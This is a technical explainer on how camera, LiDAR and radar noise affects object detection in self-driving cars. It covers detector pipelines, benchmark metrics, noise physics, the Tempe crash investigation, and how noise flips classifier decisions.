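# Robustness of perception systems to sensor noise in autonomous driving

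## How a self-driving vehicle perceives, and what counts as noise

A self-driving vehicle's perception system is the software that turns measurements from cameras, LiDAR and radar into a list of surrounding objects, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a position and a size. The vehicle needs this list to steer and brake sensibly. The measurements fluctuate even when nothing in the scene moves. A camera pixel aimed at the same grey coat gives slightly different values from one frame to the next, and the LiDAR distance to a brick wall varies by a centimetre or two. Robustness to sensor noise is the degree to which the list of objects stays correct despite these fluctuations.

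### What the sensors measure

When a pedestrian stands at the kerb 30 metres ahead, a camera records the light from her direction as a grid of coloured pixels. The grid shows edges, colours and texture in fine detail, but software has to infer distances. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, recording each one as a point with three coordinates and a reflection strength. A radar times reflected radio waves and also uses the Doppler shift (the change in frequency that motion causes) to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes.

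The sensors differ in range and precision. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical range of 50 to 150 metres for LiDAR and 200 to 300 metres for radar, but radar returns are sparser and less precisely located. Vehicles in service carry several of each sensor. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars on its sixth-generation robotaxi.

LiDAR data is sparser than pictures of it suggest. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes a recording car whose LiDAR had 64 beams spread over 26.8 degrees vertically, rotated ten times a second and collected about 1.3 million points per second. At 30 metres, this works out to one point every 9 centimetres horizontally and every 22 centimetres vertically. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 1.73 metres tall therefore receives at most 50 of the roughly 120,000 points in a scan. At 60 metres, the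 same pedestrian receives about a dozen.

### From points to a box

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a LiDAR detector that is old for the field but simple enough to follow from end to end.

The software first divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres on a side and groups the points above each square into a column, or pillar. It describes each point with nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its offset from the average of the pillar's points in three directions, and its offset from the pillar's centre in two. A small neural network then turns each pillar into 64 numbers, called features, which training has made useful for telling objects apart. The software places these features back on the ground grid to form something like an aerial picture, with 64 channels instead of three colours. A larger network processes this picture at several resolutions,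 so that the features at each spot also reflect its surroundings.

The last stage compares each spot with template boxes. The pedestrian template is 0.6 metres wide, 0.8 metres long and 1.73 metres high. For each template, the network outputs corrections to position, size and heading, along with a class score between 0 and 1, called the confidence. The confidence is used to rank boxes, but boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are not guaranteed to be right eight times in ten. Several boxes usually land on the same person, so a final step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it heavily. The whole computation took 16 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

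Noise enters at the first stage of processing, so it affects every later stage. A range error of 2 centimetres changes several of the nine numbers that describe a point, and it can move a point near the edge of a pillar into the next one.

A camera detector has the same basic structure, but it takes in pixels instead of points, and its network must also estimate depth. In their review of the field, *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) call depth estimation from a single image an ill-posed problem, since many different scenes can produce the same picture.

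### From a box to a decision

A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, so the system keeps only those whose confidence score reaches a threshold. The LiDAR detector in *lidar centerpoint*, part of the open-source driving system Autoware, ignores objects that score below 0.4 by default. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use 0.20 for stop signs and stress that the right value depends on the manoeuvre and the setting. A low threshold lets through false objects, for which the vehicle may brake without cause, while a high threshold drops real objects, to which the vehicle then fails to react.

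Suppose the pedestrian scores 0.42 in one frame and 0.38 in the next. With a threshold of 0.4, she drops off the list in the second frame, although nothing in the street has changed. Driving software reduces this flicker by tracking. In Autoware's *Reference implementation*, a tracker links detections across frames, gives each object an identity, estimates its velocity and can keep the object when a detector briefly misses it. A prediction module extends the track into the future, and the planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, checks for conflicts with that forecast.

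The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, documented these last steps in detail. On the night of 18 March 2018 a test vehicle operated by Uber struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the class switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never to "pedestrian". Each switch discarded the history of her positions, so the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or, once a class had persisted for a moment, that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact the planner generated a path around her, treating her as a static object. At 1.2 seconds the forecast placed her fully in the vehicle's path,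 too late to avoid a collision within the system's braking limits. The system then suppressed braking for a further second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms.

The system logged no sensor failures on that trip, so the crash illustrates the pipeline but is not evidence about noise. It shows that perception requires more than detecting a person. The sensors registered the woman throughout, but each time the system changed her classification, it discarded the motion data that might have shown that she was crossing.

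Current systems no longer divide the work into such separate stages. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, with a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The perception component in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and passes on learned features as well as objects. A planner that receives these features can get information about a pedestrian that was never converted to a bounding box or subjected to a threshold, but public robustness tests of object detectors still score the boxes.

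### Box overlap, precision, recall and AP

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the total that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{shared by both boxes}}{\text{covered by either box}}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the annotated pedestrian box measures 0.6 by 0.8 metres on the ground, and the detector reports a box of the same size shifted 0.3 metres along the shorter side. The two boxes share 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 square metres and together cover 0.48 + 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.72 square metres, so the IoU is 0.33. If the boxes span the same heights, the three-dimensional IoU is also 0.33.

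Whether the displaced pedestrian box counts as a detection depends on the benchmark's rules. KITTI, which is built from the Geiger recordings, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. At 50%, a box 0.6 metres wide can be off by at most 0.2 metres sideways. The displaced box fails and counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

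This rule penalises small objects most, so Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU from their detection score. Their nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by the distance between centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The box displaced by 0.3 metres passes at all four. The same error can therefore lower a detector's score sharply on KITTI and not at all on nuScenes, which is a reason for caution when comparing noise results across the two.

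Once each box counts as right or wrong, two ratios follow. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Imagine a test with four real pedestrians, for which a detector reports five boxes. Sorted by confidence, they give these running totals:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
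| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.3 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each row corresponds to a possible threshold. Average precision (AP) summarizes the table as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range and 0.75 for the next quarter, and the detector never reaches the last quarter, so AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0 = 0.69. KITTI approximates the area by sampling the curve at 40 recall levels. nuScenes excludes the regions where precision or recall is below 10%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes, and in nuScenes over the four distance limits as well.

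AP is a poor guide to performance at any single confidence threshold, but a vehicle has to pick one. If noise lowers the confidence of the third correct box from 0.5 to 0.2, the box ranks below both false alarms, and AP falls only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65. With the threshold fixed at 0.4, however, recall drops from 0.75 to 0.50, because the vehicle now detects two of the four pedestrians instead of three.

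### KITTI and nuScenes

Most robustness tests are based on two datasets. One is KITTI, recorded by day around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five dates in September and October 2011, using a car with four cameras and the 64-beam LiDAR described above. It has labels for eight classes of object, but the detection benchmark scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. According to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, the 3D benchmark has 7,481 training and 7,518 test point clouds, with matching images. The benchmark sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their height in the image and how much of them is hidden or cut off, and ranks detectors on the moderate level.

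nuScenes is larger and more varied. It consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one 32-beam LiDAR. About 19% of the annotated frames come from rain and 12% from night. Annotators drew 1.4 million boxes in 23 classes, and the detection task uses ten. Rare classes are very rare: the commonest has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common.

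Large collections of naturally degraded recordings cost too much to gather, as Song and colleagues explain, so researchers mostly take recordings from KITTI, nuScenes or the similar Waymo Open dataset and degrade them by computer. The originals serve as the clean data, although they already contain noise from the cameras and LiDARs that recorded them. A test with artificial noise therefore measures the effect of additional noise.

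### Noise, corruption, attack and label error

The word "noise" covers several different problems in this literature. One way to separate them is to imagine a parked vehicle measuring a motionless scene twice.

Sensor noise is any random difference between two measurements that does not come from the scene. Photon arrivals at a pixel vary in this way, as does the range error of a LiDAR. Averaging many measurements would reduce the noise, but a moving vehicle has little time to do so.

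Fog, a dead camera, or a LiDAR knocked out of alignment with the cameras would affect both measurements. Robustness researchers use the wider term "corruption" for noise and problems like these, meaning any degradation of the input that a test applies. Some of these other corruptions are partly random, as when raindrops scatter laser pulses, but they also systematically remove or shift information, which averaging does not restore.

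An attacker chooses a perturbation, such as a pattern stuck on a road sign, by searching for the change that most harms a particular model's performance. Random noise of the same size will seldom produce that change, so a model can withstand the noise and still fail under attack.

Label error is a fault in the annotation, not the measurement. A box may be missing, misplaced or assigned the wrong class. The model learns something false if it trains on these errors, and in testing they can make a correct detection count as a mistake. Lang and colleagues found real objects in KITTI that the annotators had overlooked. KITTI also has labelled boxes that humans failed to recognise, about 2% of those in its hard category, according to cvlibs.

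Researchers define these categories differently. Song and colleagues count motion blur as sensor noise, and Vassilev and colleagues use "adversarial" for hidden objects as well as deliberate vandalism. How a test changed the data is therefore a safer guide than the term used for the result. Strictly speaking, robustness to sensor noise concerns only the random variation. The other corruptions are relevant because many benchmarks average results over a long list of them, with noise as one item alongside fog, snow and lost data.

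### Flat and hierarchical classifiers, and meta-features

Most detectors use a flat classifier, which chooses among all final classes in one step. Researchers have proposed two kinds of change that might make the predicted class less sensitive to noise. The first is a hierarchical classifier, which uses a tree of classes, for instance "road user", then "person", then "pedestrian" or "cyclist". It either decides from coarse to fine or includes the tree in the loss, the error measure that training minimises. The second is to add meta-features, which are quantities computed from other features or from a model's outputs, such as the average or spread of the confidences that several detectors assign to the same stop sign.

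## Where noise in camera, LiDAR and radar data comes from

The amount of noise these classifiers must tolerate depends on the sensor and the scene. A camera image of a pedestrian is grainier at night than at noon. A LiDAR can locate her to within a couple of centimetres at 20 metres but may miss her at 100. The physics behind these differences also shows which noise tests resemble real driving.

### Photon noise and read noise in cameras

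During an exposure, each photon that a camera pixel registers frees an electron, and the number of electrons is the pixel's measurement. Photons arrive randomly and independently, so the counts from repeated exposures follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a pixel collects $N$ electrons on average, the standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{N}$. This variation is called photon noise, or shot noise. Better electronics cannot remove it, because it is a property of light.

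The electronics add an error of their own when they read out the count. Engineers usually treat this read noise as Gaussian, with a standard deviation $r$ that does not depend on the light. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to $N + r^2$. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of this combined noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the Poisson-Gaussian model:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}$$

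For a read noise of 3 electrons, the formula gives:

| Average electrons $N$ | Noise $\sqrt{N+9}$ | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.8 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

At 1,000 electrons, nearly all the noise comes from the light itself, and four times as much light would double the signal-to-noise ratio. At 3.5 electrons, read noise dominates, and the typical error is as large as the signal. If a pedestrian's coat is 10% darker than the road behind her, the difference at 1,000 electrons is 100 electrons against noise of about 32, which is visible in a single pixel. At 10 electrons, the difference is one electron against noise of more than four, so it is visible only after averaging many pixels, which loses fine detail.

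Night driving falls in this difficult range. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) estimate in *ISETHDR* that over large parts of a night-time road scene, a pixel 1 to 3 microns wide captures only a few dozen photons in a 16-millisecond exposure. Headlights in the same scene can be 100,000 times brighter. A longer exposure collects more photons but also more flare, which is light that scatters inside the lens. In their photographs with exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a cyclist became easier to see as the exposure grew, until flare from the headlights behind covered much of the figure. Some automotive sensors put a large and a small light detector in each pixel. In the design they simulated, the small detector is 100 times less sensitive, so it still records detail where headlights saturate the large one, but the dark areas still depend on the same few photons.

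Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, lists several effects that make up read noise. Heat frees electrons even in complete darkness, and this "dark current" grows with exposure time and temperature. For silicon, Zeng's formula implies that it roughly doubles with every 10 °C rise near room temperature. Small voltage differences between the circuits that read each row leave faint stripes. Rounding to whole digital values adds further error. Manufacturing differences between pixels produce fixed-pattern noise, which stays the same from frame to frame. A single Gaussian term only approximates this mixture, so the simple model is least accurate in the darkest scenes.

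### From electron counts to a finished picture

The camera next converts electrons to digital numbers. In the usual notation, a pixel with $x$ electrons gets the value

$$y = gx + b + \epsilon$$

where $g$ is the gain in digital numbers per electron, $b$ is a constant offset called the black level, and $\epsilon$ is the read noise. The average signal above the black level is $u = gN$. Photon noise contributes a variance of $g^2N$, which equals $gu$, so the total variance has the form $A + Bu$. In other words, it rises in a straight line with brightness.

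Raising the gain (the ISO setting in photography) brightens the picture, but it multiplies the signal and the photon noise alike, so the ratio between them stays the same. A higher gain does reduce the effect of rounding. If one digital step represents five electrons, an average of 3.5 electrons is less than one step, and most pixels read 0 or 1. With 50 times the gain, the same average is 35 steps.

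These digital numbers form the RAW image, in which the noise at one pixel is unrelated to the noise at the next. The camera's image processing changes this. Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, followed the noise through each step, because investigators can use such traces to detect forged pictures:

- **Demosaicing.** Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so software fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. If it sets a missing green value to the average of four neighbours, the error in that value has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in each of them.
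- **White balance.** The camera multiplies each colour by a different constant, which increases the noise by a different amount in each.
- **Gamma correction.** A power law brightens the shadows. With an exponent of 1/2.2, it stretches small differences about eight times as much at 1% of full brightness as at 50%. After this step the noise no longer rises steadily with brightness.
- **JPEG compression.** The software discards small, fine-grained variations within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and some of the noise goes with them.

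Measurements on real cameras are consistent with this. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) reports little correlation between the noise in neighbouring pixels of RAW images, but clear correlation in finished images. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) reports that the straight-line rule for the variance also fails in finished images.

Many corruption benchmarks add Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel of a finished picture, changing each pixel independently. This imitates sensor noise poorly, because real noise in a finished picture forms small blotches whose strength depends on brightness. Averaging over neighbouring pixels suppresses independent noise better than blotches, so a detector may find the artificial version easier in the shadows and needlessly hard in the highlights. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models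 for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, argue that a test picture is physically faithful only if the camera's processing could have produced it from some RAW measurement. Pictures with noise added after processing may not meet this condition. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) addresses the problem by adding noise to the RAW image before processing it.

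### Detecting people in the dark

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, used RAW images to find out how little light a person detector needs. The images came from AODRaw, a dataset shot with a Sony camera, whose test set shows 4,690 people, many of them in traffic. The detector was also trained on RAW images. They measured light as the average number of electrons per pixel inside a person's bounding box, and averaged the detector's average precision (AP) over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

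Darkness seemed to make no difference to detection in the real photographs. When the people were sorted by brightness into ten intervals, each with about 500 correct detections, mAP stayed between 28% and 35%. It was 32% in the darkest interval, from 3 to 34 electrons.

They then took images of 500 brightly lit people and darkened each one to a series of light levels. Their method removes electrons at random to reproduce the photon noise at each level, without changing the person's size or pose. This time, mAP fell from about 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons. Below about 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody.

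With a read noise of 3 electrons, that is the point where signal and noise are equal, so it is tempting to blame the noise. A second run, in the paper's supplement, points mostly elsewhere. In the first run the gain had stayed at its daylight setting, so the pictures became darker as well as noisier. In the second, Pais and colleagues raised the gain to make up for the lost light, as a camera's automatic ISO setting would:

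| Average electrons | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29% | 29% |
| 101 | 23% | 28% |
| 33 | 18% | 27% |
| 11 | 6% | 24% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |

Gain does not change the ratio of signal to photon noise, so the gap between the two columns must come mainly from the darkness of the picture and from rounding. The drop in the right-hand column, about a third of the original mAP, is a better estimate of the loss caused by the noise itself.

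Pais and colleagues say the real photographs did not show these effects because there were too few dark examples, and they put the number of people below 100 electrons at under 100. But their results table contains about 1,500 correct detections below 96 electrons, so a shortage cannot be the whole explanation. The camera's settings suited the scene in the dark photographs, so the test set lacked the combination of low light and low gain that made the detector fail. The darkest interval was also wide and included no one below 3 electrons. Differences in people's size may have hidden some of the remaining decline. mAP was 11% for the smallest people and 57% for the largest, so an interval with more large people could score well even in low light.

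Pais and colleagues also tested whether the artificial darkness was realistic. They paired 500 brightly lit people with 500 people of similar size in real low light, then darkened the first group to match the second. They repeated this three times with new people, and the gain matched each time.

| Images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real low light | 30% ± 2 |
| Darkened, with matched noise | 31% ± 1 |
| Darkened by scaling every pixel | 33% ± 1 |

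Darkening a daylight image by scaling every pixel also shrinks the noise, so relative noise stays as low as in daylight and the detector does slightly too well. Its results on the version with matched noise fall within the spread of its results on real images. At strict overlap thresholds, the detector scored higher on both artificial versions than on the real images, possibly because annotators draw less exact boxes in the dark, while the darkened images keep the boxes drawn for the daylight originals. Naive darkening makes a detector look more robust than it is, though the difference between the two methods is modest and comes from one detector and one camera.

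### RAW images as input

A RAW image has simpler noise than a processed one and keeps information that the camera's processing discards, so several groups have trained detectors on RAW images directly. This does not reliably improve detection. On the AODRaw dataset, *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 18.1% from RAW images and 18.4% from processed ones with one common detector, and 20.5% and 16.6% with another. Adding a small input module that estimates which parts of the scene are bright or dark raised the RAW results to 23.3% and 22.3%. With the module, the first detector still did worse in the dark, scoring 20.9% against 26.7% in normal conditions.

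*RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for unadapted RAW input, which scored below the camera's default processing on all six test sets when used with a standard network. On driving images from a 24-bit sensor, AP at 50% overlap was 30% for plain RAW, 42% for default processing and 55% for RAW with a learned correction of brightness and colour. A detector trained on plain RAW images also lost accuracy sharply when exposure, colour temperature or bit depth differed from the training data. This fits the effect of gain in the Pais experiment. Default processing evens out many differences between cameras and settings, so a detector that bypasses it must handle them itself.

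### LiDAR: range error and missing points

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and has to reach the object and return, so an error of one nanosecond in timing a reflection shifts a LiDAR point by 15 centimetres along the beam. Manufacturers state the random part of this error as precision, the standard deviation of repeated measurements. Ouster, a LiDAR maker, gives its OS1 sensor a precision of 1 centimetre between 1 and 20 metres, 2 centimetres up to 50 metres and 5 centimetres beyond, on a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light. Ouster (2020) gives the longer-range OS2 a precision of 2.5 centimetres up to 30 metres, 4 centimetres up to 60 metres and 8 centimetres beyond.

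The error grows because the reflection gets weaker. According to the standard formula in *Off-Road LiDAR Intensity Based Semantic Segmentation* (2024), the received power is

$$P_r = \frac{P_e\,\rho\cos\alpha}{R^2}$$

where $P_e$ is the emitted power, $\rho$ the reflectivity of the surface, $\alpha$ the angle at which the beam strikes it and $R$ the distance. At twice the distance a quarter of the light returns, which makes the timing less certain. Surface and angle should matter as well, but good measurements are scarce. The researchers behind *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) found no published figures for the combined effect, and simulated it from the distance bands in the OS2 specification.

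When a reflection is too weak to stand out from sunlight and the detector's own false counts, the LiDAR records no point. According to its specification, the OS2 in bright sun detects a surface of 80% reflectivity more than 90% of the time out to 210 metres. At 10% reflectivity, that range falls to 80 metres, and at 100 metres the specified detection rate is only above 50%. The pedestrian in KITTI who receives at most 50 points at 30 metres would receive four or five at 100 metres because of beam spacing alone, and about two if she wore dark clothes and half the returns were lost.

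For distant objects, missing points are a bigger problem than range error. Twelve points with independent errors of 8 centimetres still locate a surface to within about 2 centimetres on average, but they are little help in telling whether the surface belongs to a person or a post.

LiDAR loses points on shiny and very dark surfaces much closer to the vehicle. In tests for *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021), a LiDAR received a single point from the front of a car without a licence plate at distances between 30 and 50 metres, probably because the bodywork reflected the beam away like a mirror. The same LiDAR detected a person, who scatters light in all directions, out to 64 metres. In *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023), the maximum range of a short-range LiDAR fell from 10 metres on a good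 reflector to 3 metres on a poor one.

### LiDAR: points that should not be there

A LiDAR also records points where there is nothing. A common specification allows one false return per 10,000 measurements, or about a dozen in a scan of 120,000 points. These points seldom resemble an object because they are scattered over the whole scene.

Crosstalk, which is more harmful, occurs when a LiDAR picks up a pulse from another vehicle's LiDAR, either directly or after a reflection, and registers it as its own. *Robo3D* (2023) describes the result as noisy points in the area between the sensors. Researchers typically simulate crosstalk by displacing a small random share of the points by a large amount. *DSRC* (2024) adds Gaussian noise of 3 metres to 1% of the points.

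Real crosstalk has more structure than random displacement. In drone-detection tests, *SSCATeR* (2025) traced 20 of one detector's 106 false alarms and 33 of another's 332 to crosstalk. Direct pulses produced far more stray points than reflected ones, but they caused only 12 of the second detector's 33 crosstalk false alarms, while reflected pulses caused 21. The paper suggests this is because direct pulses were much brighter than any drone in the training data, while reflected ones were about as bright as a drone. Stray points probably do the most harm when they resemble a real object, and random displacement does not control for this.

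*Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) examines glare in newer, compact LiDARs, in which all pixels share one lens, as in a camera. Road signs, licence plates and safety vests reflect light straight back to its source, and some of this strong return scatters inside the LiDAR onto other pixels. The resulting glare can create a phantom wall beneath an overhead sign or hide a child under a stop sign. Spinning LiDARs such as the 64-beam model on KITTI's car largely avoid glare because they use separate optics and fire only one detector per group at a time. The common datasets therefore contain very little of it, so high scores on them are weak evidence about vehicles with the newer sensors.

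Very bright returns also distort the measured distance. The most sensitive detectors switch off for several nanoseconds after each photon, so the first photons of a strong pulse keep them from detecting later ones. The pulse seems to arrive early, and the object appears too close. Like glare, this error, called pileup, depends on brightness and recurs in every scan. Both are corruptions in the wider sense but not sensor noise.

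### Radar: thermal noise, multipath and interference

Heat keeps the electrons in a radar receiver in random motion, which produces a constant background signal called the noise floor. An echo has to rise above this floor for the radar to report an object. Radio waves spread out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the distance reduces the echo's power to one sixteenth.

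A radar also measures direction less exactly than a LiDAR. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) mounted a LiDAR and two radars on one car. The LiDAR had a horizontal resolution of 0.2 degrees, and one of the radars had a resolution of 1.25 degrees. At 60 metres, these angles correspond to widths of 0.2 and 1.3 metres. To the radar, a pedestrian close to a parked car can therefore merge with it into a single echo.

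Multipath occurs when a radar wave bounces off another surface, such as a guard rail, on its way to or from a target. Suppose a car is 40 metres away in a straight line and 46 metres away via the rail. A wave that goes out directly and comes back via the rail travels 86 metres, so the radar may report a second car at 43 metres. This ghost moves with the real car and can persist for many frames.

Radar interference comes from other vehicles' radars, and its form depends on how similar their signals are to the receiving radar's own. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) explains that a signal with matching parameters produces a ghost target, while a different signal spreads out and raises the noise floor, which can hide weak reflectors such as pedestrians and cyclists. Such ghost targets should be rare. *Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation Using Adaptive Noise Canceller*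 (2019) gives a chance of 9/750, or 1.2%, for two identical radars that sweep 750 megahertz with a receiver that accepts 9 megahertz, and cites other studies' estimates of 0.1% or less.

The rise in the noise floor is the more common problem, and Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, measured how large it can get. They placed 15 low-power radars 5 to 15 metres from a test radar, to imitate stronger ones at 55 to 165 metres. The noise floor rose by 6.5 decibels, a factor of about 4.5. Because of the fourth-power law, this shortens the maximum range by 31%:

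$$1 - 10^{-6.5/40} = 0.31$$

A second radar performed worse. With up to 30 interfering radars, its range fell from 200 to 80 metres. Its signal quality dropped most sharply with the last ten, whose signals resembled the radar's own.

A radar's method of setting its detection threshold determines which errors interference causes. One radar in the tests used a fixed threshold, and interference filled its output with false objects. Another raised its threshold along with the noise floor, which avoided these false alarms but lost weak targets. An object detector that receives only the resulting list of points cannot directly recover those targets.

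Radars are becoming more common, though thirty at close range is a severe test. Longman and colleagues also simulated a six-lane motorway. The chance of detecting a target stayed above 95% in light traffic, but fell below 20% in the busier simulations when most vehicles carried several radars and took no countermeasures.

### Random error and bias

All three sensors have both errors that change from frame to frame and errors that stay the same or drift slowly. Averaging $k$ independent measurements reduces photon noise, thermal noise and the scatter in LiDAR range by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, because these change with each measurement. Averaging does not remove fixed-pattern noise or pileup, because they recur.

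LiDAR specifications list bias and random error separately. Ouster's data sheet for the OS0 defines accuracy as the difference between the true distance and the mean of 100 measurements of a static target. The OS1 has a stated accuracy of 3 centimetres on matte surfaces and 10 centimetres on retroreflectors. Its random error at 40 metres is 2 centimetres. Averaging 100 measurements would reduce that to 0.2 centimetres, but a bias of up to 3 centimetres would remain. At ten scans per second, those measurements would take ten seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 139 metres.

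Correcting bias requires calibration instead. A camera can take an image in complete darkness and subtract it from later images, which removes most of the fixed pattern. Since dark current changes with temperature, a correction recorded in a cold camera becomes less accurate as the camera warms up.

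## How noise changes what a model reports

A moving vehicle cannot spend ten seconds averaging its measurements, so its perception models work with noisy data. The noise usually does not change the objects they report. The exceptions are easiest to understand in a classifier with two classes and a single score, and much of what is true of that classifier also applies to deep networks.

### Flipping a two-class decision

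Suppose a classifier tells pedestrians from posts by a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the input numbers, such as pixel values, $w_1$ to $w_d$ are weights, and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means "pedestrian". With only two classes, an input's positive score $m$ is its margin, the lead of the chosen class over the other.

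Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every input. The noise on input $i$ shifts the score by an amount with variance $s^2w_i^2$. The variances add up, so the score fluctuates with standard deviation $s\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The decision flips when the noise lowers the score by more than $m$, which happens with probability

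$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, the formula gives:

| Margin $m$ | Flips at $s = 1$ | Flips at $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 46% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 6 | one in a billion | 0.13% |

Doubling the noise makes flips seven times as common at a margin of 2 but has little effect at a margin of 0.2, where the decision was already close to 50/50. The drop in a test score caused by noise therefore depends on how many objects have intermediate margins.

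The flip probability depends on $m/\lVert w\rVert$, the distance from the input to the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two classes tie. A high score alone does not make a flip less likely. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten makes both the margin and the fluctuations ten times larger, so the flip probability stays the same.

The noise need not be Gaussian if many inputs contribute independently, because the sum of many small independent errors is close to Gaussian. Independence matters more than the shape of the distribution. Image processing leaves noise in small blotches, which means that the errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated. Suppose that the noise in four neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. A classifier that adds up the four pixels, each with a weight of 0.5, flips in 10.3% of cases at $m = 2$ and $s = 1$,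 compared with 2.3% for independent noise. A classifier that subtracts two of the pixels from the other two flips in only 0.2%, because much of the shared error cancels. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that, in general, correlated noise does the most harm when its strongest directions line up with the weights.

With more than two classes, each competing class has its own margin. If "post" and "cyclist" would each score higher than "pedestrian" in 2.3% of cases, the chance that at least one does is between 2.3% and 4.6%, because the same noise may put both ahead. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive an exact formula that avoids counting this overlap twice for linear classifiers with any number of classes. In the networks they examined, the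 boundaries with different competing classes were far from independent.

### Deep networks as locally linear classifiers

The margin of a deep network, $g(x)$, is not a weighted sum of the inputs. Over a small enough change it behaves almost like one, just as a short piece of a curve is almost straight. The gradient $\nabla g(x)$, which lists how steeply the margin changes with each input, then takes the place of the weights:

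$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{g(x)}{s\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The gradient differs from one image to the next, unlike the weights of a linear classifier, so two pedestrian detections with the same margin can tolerate different amounts of noise.

The approximation gets worse as the noise grows, because larger changes reach points where the curve is no longer straight. For a two-class boundary with a quadratic shape, Han and colleagues show that the maximum error rises in proportion to both the noise level and the curvature. The alternative is to count flips directly by running the network on many noisy copies of an image. For small networks on simple images, the count took about 10,000 copies per image to stabilize.

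### Why random noise has to be so large

Random noise points in no particular direction, while an attacker can push the input straight towards the decision boundary. If an input consists of $d$ numbers, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of a random perturbation lies in the direction of the boundary. Random noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest chosen perturbation to have the same effect. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is about 150,000 and the factor is nearly 400.

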